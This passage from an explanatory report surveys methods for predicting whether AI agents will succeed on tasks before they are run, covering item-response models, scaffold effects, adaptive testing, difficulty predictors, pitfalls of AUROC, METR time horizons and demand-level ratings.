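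Adding model and scaffold abilities assumes that a scaffold changes the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model, which is also open to doubt. Ge and colleagues tested alternatives on SWE-bench Verified and found that the sum did as well as any of them, with an AUROC of 0.939. But using only the larger of the two abilities gave 0.937, and so did using only the smaller. Because such different formulas score almost the same, the test provides little evidence about which is right. The data are also limited. Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis, 46 occur only once, and when a scaffold has been used with only one model, its effect can't be separated from the model's.

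A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence, which counts against simple addition. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold has the model write a full plan and then carry it out. On the easier questions, this scaffold was the best for GPT-5.5, which scored 85%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% with it, about 23 points below its best result. No single number for the scaffold's effect can fit both models. A statistical test, also based on log-odds, rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all the models equally ($p < 0.0001$).

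After Starace excluded runs affected by a fault in the provider's software, the largest difference in the experiment was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Tools may explain some of that difference, because the weakest scaffold had a different web browser and no text editor. The Haiku result doesn't have this problem, because Haiku also did clearly better in another scaffold with identical tools.

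The high AUROC for unseen pairs is compatible with these findings. Most of that AUROC comes from large differences between tasks and between agents, so an error of half a unit in an agent's estimated ability changes few rankings. But if the estimate were half a unit too high, an agent with a true 0.50 chance of success would get a prediction of 0.62. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found the same pattern across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds: when the scaffold changed, predictions of agents' scores got worse, but predictions of their order stayed accurate.

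A single ability for each model is also a simplification, because one model may be better at databases and another at web pages. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) gives each model several abilities instead. In the question-answering data of Truong and colleagues, giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUROC on held-out answers from 0.83 to 0.87. Adding more parameters for each question, such as how steeply success depends on ability, didn't help, probably because there were too few models to estimate them from.

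### Measuring a new agent with a few runs

Running a new agent on some tasks of known difficulty gives an estimate of its ability. Adaptive testing, which also comes from exams, reduces the number of runs needed by choosing each task based on the results so far. It runs the task whose predicted chance of success, $p$, is closest to 0.5, updates the estimate of ability and repeats. Under the Rasch model, the information that a run provides about ability is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. A task with $p = 0.9$ gives 0.09 instead of 0.25, so it would take nearly three such tasks to learn as much as from one with $p = 0.5$.

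Ge and colleagues simulated estimating a new agent's ability, using the recorded results of 30 model-scaffold pairs on SWE-bench Verified. Their starting estimate was the sum of the model's and the scaffold's abilities. Before any runs, it was off by 0.79 on average, an error that could change a predicted chance of success from 0.50 to 0.69. Without that starting estimate, it took about ten runs on randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. After roughly 40 runs, the starting estimate and the method of choosing tasks made little difference. Once the agent's ability has been estimated, a user can combine it with the predicted difficulty of a new issue to estimate the chance of success before running the agent.

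The largest reductions in the number of questions come from simulations that assume the model is correct. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test takers with abilities drawn from a bell curve and found that adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tried adaptive testing on a real data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. It used 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark, fitting the question difficulties to the earlier half of the runs and estimating the agent's overall pass rate in the later half. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

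| Questions asked | Random choice | Adaptive, Rasch model | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 9.79 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.40 |

With 50 questions or fewer, adaptive testing did worse than choosing questions at random. This is probably because questions the agent has a roughly even chance of answering correctly don't represent the whole benchmark. The method therefore relies on the Rasch model to predict the other results, and a single ability is probably too crude a description of the agent. A richer model with several abilities, which also let success depend more steeply on ability for some questions than for others, reduced the error at 100 questions to 1.97 points. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also accounts for these differences in steepness, but uses a single ability.

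The team nevertheless deployed the fixed sets, which contain questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Fixed sets are simpler to use because each question can run without waiting for the results of others. They also worked without refitting for five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points on 200 questions, against 1.86 for random choice. She and Lin take this as evidence that the fitted difficulties partly reflect the questions themselves, not only the agent whose results produced them. Any prediction from earlier agents' results has to assume this.

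## Do the predictions carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task?

Most of the evidence concerns programming and command-line tasks, and accuracy fell when Ge and colleagues predicted results on a benchmark they had left out of the fitting. Experiments on a wider range of tasks suggest that a language model can roughly forecast an agent's overall score from a description. Predictors rank individual tasks by difficulty moderately well if they have learned from similar tasks, and rather poorly if they haven't.

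### Measuring how predictable the reasoning is

Krsteski and Meyer collected 415,470 agent results from 17 benchmarks, which cover office work, web browsing, cybersecurity and competition mathematics as well as programming. Their main analysis includes 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. They fitted a Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty, then subtracted the benchmark's mean difficulty and divided by the benchmark's standard deviation. A predictor's score therefore doesn't improve if it only identifies which benchmarks are harder.

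Their features come from descriptions of the task, its environment and the actions an agent can take. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads these and writes up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about the task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then goes through this reasoning trace one token at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers calculate how spread out those probabilities are:

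$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\ln p_\ell(v)$$

This quantity is the entropy at position $\ell$, and $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the descriptions and the trace so far. To save time, the sum covers only the 100 most likely tokens. The entropy is 0 if the small model gives one token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is split equally between two tokens, and 2.30 if it is split equally among ten.

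Reasoning about a strange or difficult task should contain more steps that a small model predicts poorly than reasoning about a routine one. Averaging entropy over the whole trace can miss this, because one unexpected condition near the end might make a task hard but barely change the mean. Krsteski and Meyer therefore also use the spread of the entropy values and the way they rise and fall along the trace. These additions improved predictions on familiar benchmarks and did not make them worse on new ones.

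The agent that will do the task may be neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor the small model, so entropy can show that a task is unusual, but not that a particular agent will struggle with it. For short tasks such as competition problems, 4,000 tokens of reasoning may also contain a full attempt at a solution, in which case the estimate comes after some of the work has been done.

The full feature set combines entropy from five small models, measures of how much those models disagree, facts about the benchmark, the structure of the description and an embedding of the trace. Ridge regression predicts difficulty from these features.

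### From familiar benchmarks to new ones

To score the predictions, Krsteski and Meyer use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted difficulties with the order of the fitted ones. With $n$ tasks and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between task $j$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a predictor ranks four tasks 2, 1, 4, 3 and the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, every rank is off by one and $\rho$ is 0.6.

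| Features | Similar tasks in training | Whole benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the trace | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy predicts better than the other single kinds of feature, but all of these correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.399 accounts for 16% of the variation in the tasks' ranks, and 0.225 accounts for 5%. In a separate comparison of regression methods, where the correlations were slightly higher, ridge regression correctly ordered 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark when it had trained on similar tasks and 60% when it hadn't. Guessing would get 50% right.

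Results also varied a lot between the held-out benchmarks. In that comparison, ridge regression had an average correlation of 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.259, so its ranking was probably no better than chance on some benchmarks. A user with a new kind of task wouldn't know in advance whether the ranking would beat chance on it.

Predictions from more flexible methods carried over less well. A random forest, which can fit complicated patterns, had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) and the lowest on new ones (0.130). Plain linear regression's correlation fell less, from 0.451 to 0.295. The random forest had presumably learned patterns specific to particular benchmarks, such as their wording or format. Krsteski and Meyer suspect something similar happened with the small models, because using more of them improved predictions on familiar benchmarks but not consistently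 on new ones.

Embeddings carried over worst, with a correlation of 0.017. Ge and colleagues had likewise found that adding embeddings to a language model's grades made predictions for an unseen benchmark worse. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give more evidence that grades carry over better. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. A question about a story character's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used these ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly. The predictions were better than those from embeddings or from a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. The ratings probably transfer because a given level of logical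 reasoning means the same thing in any subject. But the study covers questions, not agents' tasks, and nobody has tested the 18 scales on the benchmarks that Krsteski and Meyer used.

Predicting difficulty takes fewer tokens than measuring it. Krsteski and Meyer calculate that measuring 100 tasks, with ten runs each at 100,000 tokens per run, takes about 100 million input tokens. Computing the features takes about 4 million, but this 25-fold difference depends on running each task ten times. For someone deciding whether to attempt a task once, the prediction would take 40,000 tokens and the run 100,000, a ratio of only 2.5, although tokens read by small models cost much less. The calculation also leaves out the earlier runs that supplied the training data. The method therefore suits a benchmark designer who already has results on many tasks and wants to rank new candidates, the use Krsteski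 and Meyer recommend.

### How a predictor that ignores the tasks can get a high AUROC

Krsteski and Meyer chose rank correlation because AUROC, the main measure in the study by Ge and colleagues, can make useless difficulty estimates look good. Suppose a strong agent passes eight of ten tasks and a weak agent passes two. A predictor ignores the tasks and gives the strong agent a 0.8 chance on every task and the weak agent 0.2. AUROC compares each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures, making 100 pairs. In 64 pairs, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, and the predictor gets all of these right. In another 32, both results belong to the same agent, so the estimates tie and each pair counts half. The predictor gets only the remaining 4 wrong, where the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. Its AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

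The same thing follows from the Rasch model. Take a random success, by agent $a$ on task $t$, and a random failure, by agent $a'$ on task $t'$. With predicted difficulties $\hat\beta$, and leaving ties aside,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'})$$

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the two $\hat\beta$ terms cancel and leave $P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'})$, the chance that the successful agent is the more able one. Krsteski and Meyer calculated this probability for their own data, along with the results of some other ways of assigning difficulties.

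| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC | Pairs in the same benchmark ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the results | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Shuffled between tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

The zeros arise because tied tasks count as wrongly ordered. Shuffled difficulties still get an AUROC above 0.5 because the agents' abilities help. Shuffling does worse than giving every task the same difficulty because the random differences between tasks partly obscure the differences between agents. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty yields an AUROC of 0.806, but this doesn't help someone choose between tasks from one benchmark, since those tasks all get the same difficulty.

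The criticism shows that an AUROC of 0.8 means little on its own when the data include many agents. It doesn't undermine Ge and colleagues' main result. Their baseline uses each agent's average success rate, so it already includes any accuracy gained from ranking agents, and adding task features still raised its AUROC by 0.12 on SWE-bench Verified. They also fitted and tested these predictions within one benchmark at a time, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the gain.

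This reply is weaker for benchmarks left out of the fitting, because the baseline there was each language model's raw success rate on the other benchmarks. A capable model that had attempted mostly hard tasks would still get a low rate. The fitted abilities account for task difficulty, so some of the gain may come from ranking the models better rather than from information about the new tasks. Comparing the method with a version that keeps the fitted abilities but gives every task the same difficulty would separate the two.

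A user normally has one agent and several tasks. For that user the relevant figure is an AUROC calculated for one agent at a time, which is exactly 0.5 when every task has the same predicted difficulty. (Within-task AUROC is stricter still, and any pre-run estimate gets 0.5 on it, since all runs of one agent on one task share the same estimate.)

### When a task is harder or easier than predicted

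Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using the prediction errors to find faulty tasks. They calculate a residual by subtracting the predicted difficulty from the observed one, both in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. A strongly positive residual means agents found the task harder than predicted from its description, perhaps because the description omits something the tests require. If the residual is strongly negative, the models may have seen the solution in training.

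They illustrate this with two Django tasks from an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. Agents solved it in 9% of attempts. Its observed difficulty was 1.46 and its predicted difficulty was 0.05, so the residual is +1.41. In django-11451, the fix stops the login code from querying the database when there is no username. Given a fragment of the issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix from memory, including the exact condition. Agents solved it in 72% of attempts. Its observed difficulty was −0.51 and its predicted difficulty was 0.05, so the residual is −0.56.

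Both residuals have the expected sign, but this is weak evidence for the method. The predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the predictor didn't distinguish between them, and the success rates of 9% and 72% alone would have led to the same conclusion. The negative residual of −0.56 also isn't unusual. If the predictions have a correlation of about 0.4 with observed difficulty and the residuals follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of all tasks would have a residual that low or lower.

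Low success rates alone are a good way to find faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Large positive residuals would be useful only if they were a more reliable sign of faulty tasks than low success rates are, and two examples are too few to show whether that is true.

Missing information and familiarity can also cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on django-14725, it recalled that Django had added "edit_only" around version 4.1. If many agents in a dataset had this knowledge, a task with an unfair test could have a residual near zero.

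An alternative is to inspect the tasks directly. When OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, agents examined the code, tests and failed attempts for 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. The audit, like the residual check, relies on results from earlier runs, so neither method can flag a task that no agent has tried.

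### Forecasting the score on a whole benchmark

To turn a relative difficulty into a probability, the user needs to know roughly how often the agent succeeds at that kind of task. Other benchmarks are a poor guide to this rate. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 30 benchmarks and 11,891 tasks, and found that agents had nearly saturated the function-calling benchmarks while office and professional work remained the hardest.

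The success rate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the agent's work, so a user who judges the work correctly but doesn't know the rule could still be badly wrong about the rate. The expanded collection includes 1,000 legal tasks with 60,187 checks, about 60 per task, and a run passes only if it passes every check. If the checks were independent, an agent with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 60 in 5% of runs, and an agent with a 99% chance would do so in 55%.

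In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can forecast such scores from a description. They gathered 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o into a collection called EVALCAST (PRECOG in an earlier version). For each result, a language model described the task, the data, the metric and the original prompting method, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. They checked 60 descriptions by hand and found that one revealed the dataset's identity and none revealed the score. Another model then read each description and forecast the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average size of the error in points.

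| Forecast | Results from 2023–2024 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of descriptions with similar embeddings | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's errors are about a third smaller than those of the constant forecast, even though the constant forecast uses the true average. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same kind of description, with an average error of 19.6, against 21.7 for a constant forecast on those items. That study is too small for a firm comparison, but it suggests that the task is difficult for people too.

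An average error of 15 points would be tolerable for a base rate, because if every estimate for a set of tasks is 15 points too high, the Brier score rises by only $0.15^2$, or about 0.02. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates on SWE-bench Pro were 35 points too high on average, which added about 0.12. However, the study's forecasts concern two old models, and it has no separate results for agents. Its error analysis gives some reason for caution about agents, whose tasks can have dozens of steps. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, 27% were on tasks that require several dependent steps of reasoning, and in 32% GPT-5 or another forecaster had underestimated how mistakes build up from one step to the next.

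Searching the literature helped GPT-5 slightly but didn't help Qwen3-32B. Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. With this tool, GPT-5's average error fell from 14.7 to 14.0. Qwen3-32B searched less often and with less varied queries, and its error rose from 19.6 to 20.8.

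Memory could still explain some of the accuracy, even though GPT-5 did as well on results published after its training data ended. In a stricter test, GPT-5 forecast 79 results from 52 new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for a constant forecast. GPT-5 was therefore about as accurate on results it had almost certainly never seen as it was on the earlier ones. Its average error was 9.3 points on the 23 forecasts where it stated more than 50% confidence, so its stated confidence may help identify the more reliable forecasts.

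GPT-5 also did well above chance at predicting which of two subsets of a benchmark would get the higher score when the rest of the evaluation was the same. It was more accurate when the true difference was larger. Qwen3-32B was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate at these comparisons, although its average error in predicting the scores was only about 5 points larger. Average error therefore understates GPT-5's advantage in identifying the harder of two kinds of task.

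### Asking a model what it is good at

Park and colleagues had one model forecast another's score, but a user might prefer to ask the model that will do the work how good it is at that kind of task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. Each task was to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a person has diabetes from their answers to a health survey. The models were given a description of each dataset and its target column, then forecast their own AUROC or rated their skill from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1.

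For the three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, these ratings were unrelated to how well the models did. GPT-4o's ratings correlated somewhat with its results but were a weaker guide than its behaviour on the data. The best simple guide was how much a model's predictions varied from row to row, which a user can calculate without knowing any correct answers. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUROC between the 31 original datasets for GPT-4o, and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model gives almost every person the same risk of diabetes, its predictions evidently draw on little in the data that distinguishes them. Collecting predictions for table rows takes little compute, but the equivalent for an agent would require actual runs.

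Doing well on one task was also poor evidence that a model would do well on others in the same subject. Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns of the same tables, 316 tasks in total. Differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC, and the other 81% was between columns of the same dataset. Some columns are harder for any method to predict. When the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers, the share explained by the dataset rose to 53%. GPT-4o-mini was therefore better at some subjects than others, but a user who knew its strong subjects could still misjudge how well it would do on a specific task, because the outcome was hard to predict.

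## Does a task's difficulty for people predict an agent's success?

Predictions from past results work best when agents have already tried similar tasks. Another measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs, which can be used even if no agent has attempted the task, although somebody has to guess the time for a new task. It predicts success well when tasks range from seconds to many hours, but much less well among tasks of similar length.

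### The time-horizon curve

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, pays specialists, mostly in software, to attempt tasks while it times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale by which 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2. METR then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

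$$p = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

where $t$ is the task's human time and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The slope $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. This is a Rasch model with human time in place of a difficulty fitted to agents' results.

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so its log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance is 77%. The chance reaches 80% when the task is about 24 minutes long, a fifth of the horizon.

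A slope of 0.6 is realistic. When METR fitted one slope to all models, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, which implies a slope of 0.58. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope to each model.

Fitting a separate slope for each agent makes the curve sensitive to careless failures on easy tasks. The usual curve predicts that a strong agent will almost certainly succeed on a very short task, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tried counting every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The predicted chance of success on a ten-hour task can therefore depend on how often the agent failed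 five-minute tasks.

### How quickly a fitted curve goes out of date

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A curve stays valid for the model it describes, but users switch to newer models. The table continues the illustration, with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon that starts at two hours and doubles at METR's rate.

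| Human time | Chance at the start | After 3.6 months | After 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 35% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 14% | 23% |

Somebody who kept using the original curve for seven months would underestimate the newest model's chance on an eight-hour task by 27 points.

Progress can also come in larger steps. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra, who works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

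The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. With a slope of 0.6, the ends of that interval correspond to success probabilities of 33% and 81% on a 12-hour task.

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. At a slope of 0.6, a 55% longer horizon raises a predicted 50% chance of success to 59%.

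### How closely difficulty for agents follows human time

The curve assumes that a task gets harder for agents by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this by estimating difficulty from agents' results alone and then comparing it with human time. They used a version of item response theory in which model $j$ passes task $i$ with probability

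$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

As in the Rasch model, $\theta_j$ is ability and $b_i$ is difficulty. The added $a_i$ is how sharply success on that task depends on ability. They fitted this model to the combined results from several benchmarks. For the 170 tasks in an earlier METR set, they then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

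That is a close fit, but the tasks range from single computer actions to research projects that take many hours, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. The typical error is still 44% as large as the spread in log time ($\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.44$). An error of that size still makes it possible to tell a one-minute task from a ten-hour one, but it makes it hard to tell a one-hour task from a two-hour one.

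Liu and colleagues also used the line to convert difficulty into human time for tasks that METR had not timed. On SWE-bench Verified, human annotators had sorted tasks into four categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The converted times rose from each category to the next, so these rough human labels reflect difficulty for agents on average. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of the converted times were between half and twice the time the first human team needed. The $R^2$ was only 0.45, which suggests that most tasks took people similar amounts of time or that the few misses were large. The comparison also left out challenges that no model solved.

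Estimating human time this way requires agents' results on the task, so *BRIDGE* can't provide an estimate for a new issue. For pre-run prediction, it is mainly useful as evidence that human time is a reasonable substitute for difficulty.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the method. *BRIDGE* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro and puts the best model's horizon at about two hours, whereas METR had measured about five hours for Opus 4.5. With a slope of 0.6, those two horizons would give a 31% and a 50% chance of success on a five-hour task.

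Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the straight line on 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for different task lengths. The fitted curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this set was hardly more difficult for agents than a 2-minute one. A straight line with a slope of 0.6 would predict a large difference, such as 76% success at 2 minutes and 24% at 30 minutes for an agent whose horizon is in the middle of that range.

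The flexible curve predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on every measure Nguyen and Fithian tried. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch matters little to anyone using a current agent. But METR's set had no tasks over 30 hours, and they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond that.

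### Tasks of the same length can have very different chances

A 50% estimate for two-hour tasks averages over tasks the agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it sometimes passes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5's estimated success rate was 50% on tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

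With a slope of 0.6, the curve would give all of these tasks between a 44% and 59% chance of success. That is about right on average but hardly helps anyone choose between them. An estimate of 50% for every task would have a Brier score of 0.25. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, somebody who knew every task's true success probability would score about 0.08. About a third of the error at this length would then come from chance, and the rest from differences between tasks that human time doesn't capture.

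The same pattern holds across the whole data set, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% would have done so if the standard curve gave each task's true success probability. So an agent's success on a given task is more predictable than the curve implies, but predicting it requires information other than the task's length.

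The curve can predict success even less well for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's own tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

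*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is very large for real research work. Using OpenAI's and Google's published figures on internal tasks, Naam calculates that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. If the 33-fold gap is right and the slope is 0.6, a task with an extrapolated 80% chance of success would really have a 16% chance. But the METR horizons in this comparison were converted from scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR. Critics also object that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which would make the internal horizons too short. The exact ratio is doubtful, but the gap is a reason to check METR's curve against some actual runs before applying it to messy internal work.

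### Somebody has to guess the human time

METR can time people on its tasks, but a user deciding whether to give an agent a new bug has to estimate how long a person would take to fix it. Even specialists' estimates are rough. METR compared its researchers' advance estimates with the times people later took, and concluded that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Timing a single person isn't much more accurate, with 80% of attempts within a factor of about three.

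Suppose a user estimates that a task takes two hours, which is also the agent's horizon. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of four in either direction, the true length is between 30 minutes and 8 hours. At a slope of 0.6, the chance of success is then between 77% and 23%. One estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. Allowing for this uncertainty barely changes the predicted chance of success, which for an eight-hour guess rises from 23% to about 26%. The errors mainly reduce discrimination, because they put many tasks in the wrong order.

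Some of METR's own human times are also guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it lacked valid timings. Cotra notes that guesses are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for current models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in human times. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and accounting for them lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

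If METR's times were all double the true values, the horizon would be doubled too, and a user whose estimates were also doubled would still get the right probability. But the probability will be wrong if the user's estimates and METR's times are on different scales. METR's specialists have about five years of experience on average but don't know the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A company is more likely to ask an engineer who knows the code for an estimate. Suppose a job takes that engineer two hours and would take a newcomer eight. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, entering the engineer's time would give a 50% chance of success, when the right estimate is 23%.

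Language models can instead estimate how long a task would take a person, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for each task. The prompts included the full task description and examples of easy and hard tasks with their times. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too close together and separated the longer categories poorly. On Cybench, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

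A user could correct a consistent overestimate fairly easily by dividing every guess by the same number. Guesses that are too close together are a bigger problem, because spreading them out also enlarges their errors. The experiment measured how well the models guessed human time, but a guess that is wrong about people could still help predict an agent's success. Testing this would require entering the guesses into the curve and scoring the resulting probabilities against actual runs.

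### Rating what a task demands

The time a task takes people combines everything that makes it hard into one number. A two-hour task may need obscure knowledge or a long chain of careful reasoning, and an agent can be much better at one than the other. Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales measure these demands separately. Their collection of rated questions is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), its first version draws on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks and contains 289,944 ratings.

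A language model rates each question by comparing the question's text with a written rubric for each scale. Level 0 means that the question makes a negligible demand of that kind, and 5+ means that the demand exceeds the highest example in the rubric. The ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need, not how many models or people succeed, so they stay the same as models improve. A difficulty score based on the share of models that fail would drop as models improve.

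Zhou and colleagues turn the ratings into a probability by training an assessor, a separate predictor that learns from the ratings and from a model's past successes and failures. They also give the assessor a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

A simplified example shows why separate ratings can help. Suppose an assessor has learned that a model's log-odds of success are

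$$5 - 0.5\,k - 1.2\,r$$

where $k$ is the level of specialised knowledge a question needs and $r$ the level of logical reasoning. A question with $k = 4$ and $r = 1$ has log-odds of 1.8, or an 86% chance. One with $k = 1$ and $r = 4$ has log-odds of −0.3, or 43%. The levels add up to 5 in both cases, so a single total would treat the questions as equally hard. A model that is weak on knowledge but strong on reasoning would have different weights, and the order of the two questions could reverse.

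The assessor's good results on unfamiliar questions may not carry over to agents, because agents' tasks also depend on things the text may not mention, such as the state of the code and the available tools. The closest equivalent for agents is Ge and colleagues' list of 15 grades, some of which came from exploring the project.

Demand ratings also don't require a guess at how long a task would take a person, although they do require a record of the model's past results. They might partly explain why a model passes some tasks and fails others of the same length. One test would be to rate the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always passed and those it always failed, then check whether the ratings separate the two groups.

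## Do a model's internal activations show whether it will succeed?

A model's stated chance of success may leave out information that its network has computed. A probe is a small statistical model that tries to extract this information from the activations. On single questions, probes usually predict success better than methods that use only the question's wording, though often not by much. No one seems to have published a test of whether a probe can predict the result of an agent's whole run from its activations before the first action.

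### How a linear probe works

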